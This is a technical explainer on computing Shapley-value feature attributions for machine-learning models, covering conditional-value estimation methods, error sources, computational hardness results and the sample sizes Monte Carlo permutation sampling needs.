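Collecting 100 matches on 20 features would take about 105 million rows. Correlated features match more often, but continuous ones hardly ever match exactly.

In the two-row example, $v(\{3\})$, $v(\{1, 3\})$ and $v(\{2, 3\})$ have no estimates. The attributions of all three features depend on these values, so the missing matches for feature 3 leave features 1 and 2 without attributions too.

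Adding the explained input to the data guarantees one match for every coalition, but the result can be badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x_1, x_2) = 10x_2$ with two independent features and a dataset of 100 rows. The prediction to explain is 10, for an outlier row (5, 1), while the average prediction is about 0. No other row has $x_1 = 5$, so the estimate of $v(\{1\})$ is the outlier's prediction, 10. The estimate of $v(\{2\})$ is also 10. Feature 1 appears to add 10 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which gives it an attribution of 5. The correct attribution is 0, because the model ignores feature 1 and the features are independent.

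The same thing happens with any number of continuous features. If each value occurs only once in the data, any single feature identifies the explained row, so every nonempty coalition has the value $f(x)$. The first feature in each order gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives each of the $n$ features an equal share, $(f(x) - v(\emptyset))/n$, regardless of the model.

### Ways to estimate conditional values

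Every practical method therefore has to use information from rows that don't match exactly. The simplest is similarity weighting, which uses near matches instead. For a given coalition, we weight each row by how close it is to the explained input on the present features. We then copy the absent features from each row into the explained input, run the model, and take the weighted average of the outputs. For the height of 5.879 feet mentioned earlier, the estimate might use everyone between 5.854 and 5.904 feet.

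Similarity weighting needs only the background rows and a measure of distance, though distance is hard to define for a feature such as occupation. The user also has to choose how close a row must be to count. A narrow range leaves few rows and a noisy estimate, while a very wide one weights all rows equally and gives the marginal value instead. When many features are present, even the nearest rows may be far away.

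A Gaussian model assumes that the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. We estimate the mean and variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair, and standard formulas then give the distribution of any absent features given any present ones. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the present one equals 2, the absent one has mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. We draw values from that distribution, run the model being explained on each completed input and average the outputs. With 20 features, we estimate only 230 numbers, so a modest dataset can be enough. If the data are far from Gaussian, however, more rows won't correct the error. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption by transforming each feature separately to a Gaussian scale and converting the draws back, but it still assumes a Gaussian form for the dependence between features.

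Generative models learn the conditional distributions without assuming a fixed formula for them. One type, a variational autoencoder, trains on rows with some features hidden and learns to fill them in with plausible values. To estimate $v(S)$, we hide the input's features outside $S$, draw many completions and average $f$'s outputs on them. Training requires enough data to show how the features depend on one another, but it doesn't involve $f$, so researchers can reuse the network to explain other models of the same data. Chen and colleagues caution that it is hard to check whether such a network has learned all the conditional distributions accurately.

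Regression methods estimate the coalition values directly. Among all functions of the features in $S$, the conditional expectation predicts the original model's output $f(X)$ with the smallest mean squared error, so a regression model trained to predict $f(X)$ from those features estimates $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. Fitting a separate model for each coalition requires $2^n - 2$ regressions, since the empty and full coalitions need none.

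A surrogate model replaces all of these regressions with one. We copy each training row several times, hide different features in each copy, add markers to indicate which ones are hidden, and train the surrogate to reproduce the original model's output for the complete row. With three features, each row has six masked copies. With 16 features, 1,000 rows would become 65.5 million, so large problems require a random selection of masks. The original model runs only once per training row, and each coalition value then takes one run of the surrogate. (Amortised explainers, which a later section covers, output the attributions themselves.)

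### How the methods compare

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* extends an earlier comparison of these methods and repeats its hardest simulation. The data had eight Gaussian features, with correlations between neighbouring features ranging from 0 to 0.9, and the explained model included curved effects and interactions. Each method used 1,000 training rows to explain 250 test inputs. The researchers could calculate the true Shapley values because they knew the distribution. They evaluated all 256 coalitions so that coalition sampling would not affect the results.

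Gaussian and copula models were the most accurate, but their assumptions matched the simulated data. Their accuracy fell considerably when the researchers switched to a skewed distribution. Among the more flexible methods in the earlier comparison, generative models did best at low to moderate correlations and separate regressions at high ones. In the same comparison, the marginal method became relatively more accurate with training sets of 100 rows, because such a small sample contains little information about the dependence between features.

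The newer paper added TabPFN, a network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that makes predictions from a table of examples without retraining. Using it as the separate regression for each coalition gave the best results of any regression method in the simulation and the best scores on three of five real-data tasks. On one of those three, with shellfish measurements, it improved on the previous best method by 3.3% and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although the two times come from different kinds of hardware. Tree-based regressions did better on the other two tasks, where the models being explained were also tree-based.

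The true attributions are unknown for real data, so these scores measure how closely the estimated coalition values predict the model's output. Even a perfect estimate would leave some error, because the absent features also affect the output. The scores can therefore rank the methods, but they can't measure how far the best one is from the true attributions.

### Inputs at the edge of the data

Average accuracy can also hide large errors for individual inputs. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, examined the errors for each of 250 test inputs in the same kind of simulation, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features. Under every method, the same inputs had the largest errors. They were the ones farthest from the centre of the training data, where there were few rows from which to learn how the features depend on each other. Methods that assumed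 the correct distribution had smaller errors for these inputs, but the errors were still larger than those near the centre.

Some of this pattern arises because unusual inputs often have predictions far from the average, which makes their attributions larger and allows larger absolute errors. Olsen acknowledges this and finds that most methods still identified the influential features in the examples he examined. The errors matter less to a user who only wants a rough ranking than to one who uses the numbers in further calculations.

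In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the correct attribution was zero, so the question of scale does not arise. They added a pure noise feature to the bike-rental and census data. Its values were usually near 0, but about one in a thousand was near 10. They then trained a surrogate on the full training set. For the census data, this set had 32,561 rows, so only about 33 contained the rare values. When the explained input had one of these values, the surrogate gave the noise feature a large attribution.

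This is a serious problem for anomaly detection, where the inputs that most need explaining often lie in sparse regions. Not all anomalies do, however. Idé and Abe define an anomaly as a large gap between predicted and observed outcomes, and some of the anomalies they found in the housing data had ordinary feature values.

### Why more model calls don't fix the data

Let $\phi$ be the true Shapley value, $\phi_B$ the exact Shapley value for the value function estimated from the available data, and $\hat\phi$ the result of sampling coalitions with that value function. The total error has two parts:

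$$\hat\phi - \phi = \underbrace{(\hat\phi - \phi_B)}_{\text{sampling coalitions}} + \underbrace{(\phi_B - \phi)}_{\text{data}}.$$

Evaluating more coalitions reduces only the sampling error. In the example of the outlier (5, 1), we evaluated all four coalitions, so there was no sampling error, but the attribution for feature 1 was still off by 5.

The worked example shows how the two parts combine. With the two kinds of background row equally common, feature 2 has a true attribution of 0.25. For $K$ random orders and $B$ random rows, its standard error is approximately

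$$0.25\sqrt{\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{B}}.$$

| | 100 orders | 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 background rows | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 background rows | 0.025 | 0.0035 |

With 100 rows, using 100 times as many orders reduces the error by less than a third, and the error cannot fall below 0.025 however many are used. Extra orders do not reduce the error for feature 1, because its marginal contribution is the same in every order. Some samplers draw a new background row for each order, so a longer run also uses more of the data, but they reach the same limit once they have used all the available rows.

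Zhao and colleagues divide the data part of the error into observation bias and structural bias. Observation bias comes from using a finite dataset and shrinks as the dataset grows. Structural bias comes from wrong assumptions, such as treating dependent features as independent, and would remain with unlimited data. Reducing one often increases the other, since a flexible model makes fewer assumptions but needs more rows. In their test of dataset size, the flexible surrogate was much more sensitive to small samples than the marginal method, and on the census data its error was still much higher at 10,000 rows.

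They also included weekly working time in the census data twice, once in hours and once in minutes. The two features contain the same information, so conditional values should give them equal credit. The surrogate gave some credit to both but not equal amounts, so its conditional values were inexact.

A user can measure some of these errors by repeating the calculation. Changing the sampled coalitions while keeping the background fixed shows the sampling error. Drawing new background rows while keeping the coalitions fixed, as Idé and Abe did with their housing samples, shows the error from limited data. If the results vary more when the background changes, the user needs more rows or a better selection of them. Neither test detects structural bias, because every repetition relies on the same wrong assumption.

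## How fast does the exact computation grow with the number of features?

If the user can only query the model, the exact computation doubles with each added feature, because it requires the value of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features.

To see why we can't skip any, suppose we have evaluated all the coalitions except one, $T$. If $v(T)$ turns out to be 1 higher than we assumed, the attribution of each feature in $T$ rises by

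$$\frac{(|T|-1)!\,(n-|T|)!}{n!}$$

and the attribution of each feature outside $T$ falls by

$$\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}.$$

Neither number is ever zero. In the worked example, raising $v(\{2,3\})$ from 1 to 2 would add 1/6 to the attributions of features 2 and 3 and subtract 1/3 from that of feature 1. We also can't infer a missing coalition's value from the others. With binary features, an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, each coalition corresponds to a different input, and an unknown model could return any value for it.

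The exact computation uses the same coalition values for every feature, so explaining all the features takes no more model calls than explaining one. The table is based on 100 background rows and sequential model calls that take one millisecond each.

| Features | Coalitions | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 410,000 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 105 million | 29 hours |
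| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 3.4 years |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{32}$ | $4 \times 10^{21}$ years |

More hardware makes exact computation feasible for only slightly more features. A thousand machines would finish the 30-feature job in about 30 hours but would need three and a half years for 40 features. Replacing the background rows with a single baseline cuts the running time by a factor of 100, but adding seven features cancels that reduction.

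### When the user knows the model's formula

Someone who knows how the model works may not need to evaluate every coalition. In a linear model, for example, each marginal attribution takes one subtraction and one multiplication. We need some terms from complexity theory to describe which other models allow a shortcut.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size $n$, such as $n^3$. With 100 features, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

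NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Checking a proposed split only takes addition, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every list. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but whether P equals NP is still an open question.

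The class #P ("sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many equal splits a list has. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero.

*On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) proves that computing the Shapley value is #P-hard for weighted majority games. In such a game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition has value 1 if it holds more than half of all the votes and 0 otherwise. The proof uses the Shapley value to count the ways to split a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

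In a voting game, four players have 3, 5, 6 and 8 votes and a fifth has one, so a majority is 12 of 23. The fifth player changes the result only by joining a coalition with exactly 11 votes, which is half of the other players' total of 22. The two such coalitions, {3, 8} and {5, 6}, each have a weight of $2!\,2!/5! = 1/30$ in the Shapley formula, so the fifth player's Shapley value is 2/30. Multiplying this value by 30 gives the number of groups of the other four players' vote counts that add up to half their total, so a fast way to compute the value would also be a fast way to count these groups. The general proof uses lists of numbers in which all such groups have the same size, so they all have the same weight.

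This game is also a simple predictive model. A lender's scorecard might add up points for yes-or-no features and approve anyone with more than half of the points. Its coalition values are the same as the game's if the applicant has every feature and the baseline has none. Computing exact baseline attributions for its decisions is therefore #P-hard. But the difficulty depends on large weights. With 30 features and 1,000 points in total, a program can count the coalitions by size and score in under a million additions per feature.

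Deng and Papadimitriou also describe a game whose Shapley value is easy to compute. The players are cities, each pair of cities has a road with a certain income, and a coalition earns the income from the roads between its members. The two cities at the ends of a road share its income equally, so each city's Shapley value is half the total income of its roads. The product $x_2x_3$ in the worked example behaves like a road between features 2 and 3, which is why each got 0.5. Deng and Papadimitriou point out that such results depend on how the game is represented. A list of roads has about $n^2$ entries, while a list of arbitrary coalition values has $2^n$.

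### Independent features

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that for any model with discrete, independent features, computing the attributions is as hard as computing the model's expected output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. A polynomial-time algorithm for either one gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the other. The result covers both marginal and conditional values, because they are equal when the features are independent.

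One direction follows from efficiency, the property that the attributions sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Subtracting that sum from the prediction $f(x)$ gives the expected output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.

The other direction is more surprising, because it replaces exponentially many coalition values with a modest number of averages. Suppose the features are binary, the explained input is all ones, and feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $p_j$. Choose a positive number $z$ and change each probability to

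$$p_j' = \frac{p_j + z}{1+z}.$$

This is the same as making each feature present with probability $z/(1+z)$, which sets it to 1, and otherwise drawing it from its usual distribution. The expected output under the new probabilities, $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$, is therefore a weighted average of all the coalition values. The weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

$$(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[f] = \sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k V_k,$$

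where $V_k$ is the total value of all the coalitions with $k$ features. Computing the left side for $n+1$ different values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which we can solve for the totals.

To find the attribution of feature $i$, we apply this to the other features twice, once with feature $i$ fixed at its real value and once with it drawn from its distribution. For each coalition size, subtracting the second total from the first gives the sum of feature $i$'s marginal contributions to coalitions of that size. These sums are enough to compute the attribution because the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size.

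We can try this on the model $2x_1 + x_2x_3$ with the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. For feature 2, the right side of the equation is $1.5 + 4.5z + 3z^2$ when the feature is present and $1.25 + 3.75z + 2.5z^2$ when it is absent. The difference is $0.25 + 0.75z + 0.5z^2$, so adding feature 2 raises the value of the empty coalition by 0.25, the values of the two coalitions with one other feature by a total of 0.75, and the value of the coalition with both other features by 0.5. Weighting these increases by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives feature 2 an attribution of 0.375.

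A model with 30 features would need 60 expected outputs per feature, or 1,800 in total, instead of a billion coalition values. This helps only if each expected output is easy to compute. It is easy for a decision tree because every input reaches exactly one leaf, so we can multiply each leaf's prediction by the probability of reaching it and add up the results. Van den Broeck and colleagues list linear regression and sums of trees among the other easy cases.

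Logistic regression is not on the list, although it is one of the simplest models in common use. They proved that computing its expected output is #P-hard even when every input is equally likely, so computing its attributions is too. The proof again relies on counting equal splits of a list of numbers. Neural networks with sigmoid activations are at least as hard, because each of their neurons is a logistic regression.

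This applies to attributions for the predicted probability. The log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so each attribution for the log odds takes one multiplication. A bank that explains its credit scores on the log-odds scale avoids the problem, though its customers may find the numbers harder to interpret.

### Dependent features

With dependent features, conditional values can be hard to compute even for a trivial model. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature (such as a disease) influences all the others (such as its symptoms), and the others are independent of each other once its value is known. Their model returns the disease feature and ignores the symptoms. Deciding whether the conditional attribution of the disease exceeds a given threshold is still NP-hard.

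Each individual coalition value is easy to compute. If the disease is absent from the coalition, the value is the probability of the disease given the symptoms in the coalition. By Bayes' rule, this probability is a logistic function of a sum with one term for each of those symptoms. Summing it over all sets of symptoms leads to much the same counting problem as logistic regression. The marginal Shapley values of this model take almost no computation, because the disease gets its value minus its average and every symptom gets zero.

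The assumed input distribution affects how hard the attributions are to compute as well as what they mean. Under a naive Bayes distribution, conditional Shapley values are hard to compute even for a model that returns a single feature, so switching to a simpler model wouldn't make them easy to compute.

Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved that computing SHAP values is #P-hard when the distribution is the dataset itself, even for models that return one feature. Averaging any function over the dataset takes only one pass through the rows. But each coalition needs its own average, over the rows that match the explained input on the coalition's features, and the number of coalitions is still exponential.

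The result covers conditional values computed from exact matches, with a value of zero for coalitions that no row matches. It does not apply to the marginal values that KernelSHAP computes from the same rows. It also rules out less than it seems to, because exact matching is a poor way to estimate conditional values, as the outlier (5, 1) showed.

Exact computation is easier under some kinds of dependence between features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives polynomial-time algorithms for the case where the features form a chain, with each one depending directly only on the one before it. The algorithms cover decision trees and weighted automata, which process a sequence by multiplying matrices. The chain assumption is plausible for measurements taken over time, but less so for the fields of a loan application.

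### Baseline, marginal and conditional values compared

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three value functions across several types of model. It covers independent features, empirical distributions and hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences the features' values. In the table, "hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would refute a standard conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

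| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add or average their trees' outputs | Polynomial | Polynomial for all three distributions | Polynomial for independent features, hard for the other two |
| Tree ensembles that output the class with the most votes | Hard | Hard, even for independent features | Hard, even for independent features |
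| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | Hard | Hard, even for independent features | Hard, even for independent features |
| Recurrent networks with ReLU activations | Hard | Hard, even for independent features | Hard, even for independent features |

For the models in the top row, marginal values can be computed exactly when features are dependent, but there is no comparable method for conditional values. This is partly because marginal values are averages of baseline values over the background rows, so if one baseline calculation takes polynomial time, repeating it for every row does too. Conditional values can't be split up this way because the relevant rows change with the coalition.

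Marginal attributions are easy to compute for a random forest that averages its trees' probabilities but hard for one that outputs only the majority vote, even if both contain exactly the same trees. The proof for voting ensembles starts from 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. For $m$ conditions, the proof uses one tree per condition, which votes yes if the condition holds and an extra feature equals 1, plus $m-1$ trees that always vote no. A majority of these $2m-1$ trees is $m$, so the ensemble outputs yes only if all $m$ conditions hold.

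With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, each coalition of the original variables represents one setting of them. Adding the extra feature changes the output only if that setting satisfies every condition. The extra feature's attribution is therefore positive if the conditions have a solution and zero otherwise. Even deciding whether a baseline attribution is zero is NP-hard for these models.

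For neural networks, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) suggests that width matters more than depth. The paper studies marginal values for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing these values exactly is hard even with a single hidden layer, but if the width of the layers is fixed, the time is polynomial in the number of features at any depth. The algorithm first converts the network into a chain of small arrays, which takes time proportional to $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the number of matching inputs a neuron needs before it activates. With $R = 10$, this factor is 100,000 for a width of 5 and $10^{50}$ for a width of 50. The result is of little use for ordinary networks, which are usually much wider and don't have binary weights.

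### What hardness does not rule out

These results concern the worst case as problems grow without limit. A logistic regression with 12 features belongs to a #P-hard class, but evaluating all its coalitions takes seven minutes at the speeds assumed above. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) makes the same point about NP-hard problems in general. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, a large family of these problems, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware. Exact Shapley values for an arbitrary black box can't benefit from better algorithms because all $2^n$ values are necessary, and a million-fold speed-up would allow only 20 more features in the same time.

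Hardness of exact computation also leaves room for approximation, depending on how we measure the error. An additive guarantee keeps each estimate within a fixed distance of the true attribution, such as 0.01. A multiplicative guarantee keeps it within a fixed factor $C$, so a positive attribution has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\phi_i \le \hat\phi_i \le C\,\phi_i.$$

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) explain why estimating Shapley values to within a multiplicative factor is NP-hard in general. Suppose one value function is zero for every coalition, and another is zero for every coalition except a single unknown $S$. All attributions are zero under the first function, so the only estimate within any factor of them is exactly zero. Under the second, the features in $S$ have small positive attributions, and an estimate of zero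 is not within any factor of those. To meet the guarantee, an algorithm therefore has to find out whether $S$ exists. If the value function is a black box, this can take all $2^n$ evaluations. If it is given as a logical circuit, the algorithm has to decide whether any input makes the circuit output 1, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

An additive guarantee is much easier to meet in this example. With 20 features, 10 of them in $S$, and $v(S) = 1$, the features in $S$ have attributions of about 0.0000005, so an estimate of zero is close enough for almost any purpose. More generally, when the marginal contributions have a limited range, averaging a random sample of them gives an additive error that shrinks as the sample grows, without the need to evaluate exponentially many coalitions.

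The distinction matters for audits. A lender's model could use an applicant's sex only for one exact combination of the other features. Random sampling would almost certainly miss that combination and report an attribution of zero. That estimate is accurate enough to explain a typical decision, but it can't prove that the model never uses sex.

Musco and Witter also prove a bound for their own estimator, a modified KernelSHAP. With high probability, its estimates satisfy

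$$\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma \sum_i \phi_i^2.$$

For a fixed $\epsilon$, which the user chooses, the number of coalitions grows only slightly faster than $n$. $\epsilon$ limits the error relative to the attributions as a whole, so a small attribution can still have a large relative error. The number $\gamma$ depends on the model and the input. It is zero if the features contribute independently, and it grows as interactions account for more of the coalition values.

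In the example with a single non-zero coalition, $\gamma$ is 184,755. Making $\epsilon$ small enough to compensate would require more evaluations than there are coalitions, so the bound is consistent with the hardness result. Musco and Witter measured $\gamma$ for tree ensembles on four datasets with 4 to 12 features. The median $\gamma$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and on every dataset at least three quarters of the explained inputs had a $\gamma$ below 1. They couldn't measure $\gamma$ for larger models, because calculating it requires all $2^n$ coalition values.

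## How does Monte Carlo sampling reduce the cost, and how many model calls does it take?

Exact Shapley values require evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions of features, but averaging marginal contributions over a random sample of feature orders can closely approximate them with far fewer. The user chooses how many orders to sample, so the number of model calls depends mainly on the desired accuracy and on how much the marginal contributions vary.

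### Permutation sampling

The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a random order of the $n$ features, with every order equally likely.
2. Run the model on a background row.
3. Following the order, replace the row's values with those of the explained input, one feature at a time, and run the model after each replacement.
4. Record each change in output as the marginal contribution of the feature just replaced.
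5. Repeat for $K$ orders and average each feature's contributions.

In the worked example, with the model $2x_1 + x_2x_3$ and the baseline (0, 0, 0), suppose the order is 3, 1, 2. The inputs are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the outputs are 0, 0, 2 and 3. Feature 3 gets 0, feature 1 gets 2 and feature 2 gets 1.

Replacing the features in one order takes $n+1$ model calls per background row and updates the estimate for every feature. The output after one replacement is also the output before the next, so each feature after the first needs one new call instead of two. *MinShap* (2026), a method for finding redundant features, avoids the same repeated evaluation in a setting where each coalition value requires fitting a new model.

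The estimate is unbiased, which means that its expected value is the true Shapley value, $\phi_i$. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all $n!$ orders, so its expected contribution in a randomly drawn order is also $\phi_i$, and averaging $K$ such contributions doesn't change the expectation. The contributions of different features in the same order depend on one another, but this doesn't affect any feature's expected contribution.

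*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson et al., 2022) credits Castro, Gómez and Tejada with the first Monte Carlo sampling method for general games, published in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Mann and Shapley had already used Monte Carlo simulation for voting games, according to *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh et al., 2013).

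Štrumbelj and Kononenko adapted the idea to model predictions a year later. They estimated one feature at a time, drawing a new order for each sample and running the model once with the feature's real value and once without it, so one sample for each of the $n$ features takes $2n$ calls. Chen and colleagues note that going through all the features in one order instead halves the number of evaluations and makes the attributions add up exactly. Estimating features separately, however, lets the user draw more samples for the features whose contributions vary most.

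### One background row per order

Averaging each coalition value over 100 background rows takes $100(n+1)$ model calls per order for $n$ features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead drew one random input, here a background row, with each order. The estimate is still unbiased because marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline values for the individual rows, and the sample averages over rows and orders together. For 50 features and 1,000 orders, the number of calls falls from 5.1 million to 51,000. At one millisecond per call, the time falls from 85 minutes to 51 seconds. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also draws one random order and one random instance per sample.

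The disadvantage is that each draw is noisier. Let $D_i(\pi, b)$ be the contribution of feature $i$ in order $\pi$ with background row $b$. Its variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_i) = \mathrm{Var}_\pi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_b[D_i]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_b(D_i)\bigr].$$

The first part comes from the choice of order and the second from the choice of row. Averaging over all rows at every coalition removes only the second.

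Suppose half of the 100 rows in the worked example are (0, 0, 0) and half are (1, 1, 0). If each order uses one randomly drawn row, feature 2 contributes 1 when the row is (0, 0, 0) and feature 3 comes before feature 2 in the order, and 0 otherwise. It contributes 1 in a quarter of the draws, so the variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. If each order instead averages over all 100 rows, the contribution is 0.5 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.0625. Single-row draws therefore need three times as many orders for the same accuracy, but each order takes a hundredth of the calls, so the total number of calls is about 33 times smaller.

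Feature 1 is an exception. Its contribution depends on the row but not on the order, so a single order with all 100 rows gives its exact attribution in 400 calls. A hundred single-row draws also take 400 calls, but leave a standard error of 0.1. A user can avoid this error by using each row once, with a new order each time, instead of picking rows at random.

Single-row draws remove the factor $B$ from the number of model calls but don't reduce the amount of data required.

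### How many orders are enough for any model?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value, using only the range of the draws. For $K$ contributions with range $r$, the difference between the largest and smallest possible values, it gives

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \epsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2K\epsilon^2}{r^2}\right).$$

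If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, a contribution can be anything from −1 to 1, so $r = 2$ and the right side becomes $2\exp(-K\epsilon^2/2)$.

We want all $n$ estimates to be within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The chance that at least one is outside the margin is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so it is enough to keep each of them below $\delta/n$. Setting $2\exp(-K\epsilon^2/2) = \delta/n$ and solving for $K$ gives

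$$K = \frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Maleki and colleagues derive the bound for a single player. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to select text for a language model, gives the same bound for all players at once. The table assumes $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, one background row per order, and one millisecond per model call.

| Features | Orders | Model calls | Time | Coalitions for exact values |
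|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,800 | 53,000 | 53 seconds | 1,024 |
| 50 | 6,100 | 310,000 | 5 minutes | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 6,600 | 670,000 | 11 minutes | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 | 8,500 | 8.5 million | 2.4 hours | $1.1 \times 10^{301}$ |

Doubling the number of features adds only about 555 orders, because $n$ appears inside a logarithm. But each order gets longer, so the total number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of features.

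For models with few features, the exact calculation takes fewer model calls than sampling enough to meet this guarantee. With a single baseline, sampling takes fewer calls only for models with 17 or more features. With 100 background rows, it takes fewer calls for models with nine or more, because the exact calculation has to run every coalition on every row.

An error of 0.05 is also rather large when the attributions add up to less than 1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 25 times as many calls, or 7.8 million for 50 features.

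### How many are enough when the variance is known?

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the contributions jump between −1 and 1. Most contributions vary much less than that. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, the average over $K$ orders has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$ and is approximately normally distributed when $K$ is large. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, so a margin of $\epsilon$ requires

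$$K = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, about 384 orders are enough, which requires about 19,600 model calls for 50 features. Halving the error to 0.005 quadruples this to about 78,000 calls.

This count applies to each feature separately, so we expect two or three of 50 estimates to miss the margin. To be 95% confident that all 50 fall within it, we replace 1.96 with 3.29, which nearly triples the number of model calls.

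Maleki and colleagues object that the normal approximation is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and that its error for a finite number is unknown unless we know how the contributions are distributed. When the variance is known, they recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and requires $\sigma^2/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ orders. The next table compares the methods for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

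| Method | What the user must know | Guarantee covers | Orders | Calls for 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | $\sigma = 0.1$ | Each feature separately | 384 | 19,600 |
| Normal approximation | $\sigma = 0.1$ | All 50 together | 1,083 | 55,000 |
| Chebyshev | $\sigma = 0.1$ | Each feature separately | 2,000 | 102,000 |
| Hoeffding | Outputs between 0 and 1 | Each feature separately | 73,800 | 3.8 million |
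| Hoeffding | Outputs between 0 and 1 | All 50 together | 152,000 | 7.8 million |

The objection is correct, but for ordinary contributions a few hundred orders usually bring the distribution of the average close enough to normal. More seriously, users have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same kind of sample, which may miss rare effects. Suppose a feature raises the output by 1 in 2% of the orders and does nothing in the others, so its attribution is 0.02. In 13% of runs with 100 orders, no order would show the effect, and both the estimate and its estimated standard error would be zero.

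A standard deviation of 0.1 is also too low for some features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured the variance of single draws for eight types of classifier on 23 datasets. For the most variable feature in each dataset, the variance ranged from 0.03 to 0.44, or a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.66. With a variance of 0.44, a margin of error of 0.01 would take about 16,900 samples. With the theoretical maximum variance of 1, it would take about 65,000 at 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features. In their tests on small synthetic datasets, about a thousand samples per feature gave reasonably low errors, and with more than 10,000 all the estimates were very close to the exact values.

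### What makes the variance large

A feature's contribution changes from one order to another mainly because features interact. In a purely additive model with a single baseline, each feature contributes the same amount in every order, so one order gives the exact answer. By contrast, if a model multiplies $k$ features together, with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, only the last feature in each order contributes anything. Each feature's attribution is then $1/k$, and its contribution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k-1}/k$ across orders. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the attribution takes $100(k-1)$ orders, which is 100 for two features and 900 for ten.

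Correlated features also make estimates of conditional values noisier, even when the model has no interactions. In the earlier example of a model that returns $x_1$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the feature that comes first in the order gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing. Over random orders, each feature's attribution averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Marginal values for this model don't depend on the order. Correlation makes them noisier only if the model has learned an interaction between the correlated features.

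Rare large effects are harder to deal with because they can be absent from the sample. Maleki and colleagues show that when the range of the contributions is much larger than the Shapley value, the error grows only with the square root of the range. But their formula contains unknown constants, so a user can't use it to calculate how many orders to sample.

The variance also depends on what the model has learned. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that models that had learned little or nothing took few samples to explain, because their outputs hardly varied. A neural network that had overfitted random data took many.

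More features don't necessarily mean more variance. When each feature is sampled separately, the total number of samples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the sum of the features' variances. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's measurements, this sum was at most 0.28 for a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 279 features, but 1.62 for an artificial logic problem with six. Explaining one arrhythmia prediction still took over an hour with one of the models. By their formula, the explanation needed fewer than 20,000 samples, so slow model calls must have been the main cause.

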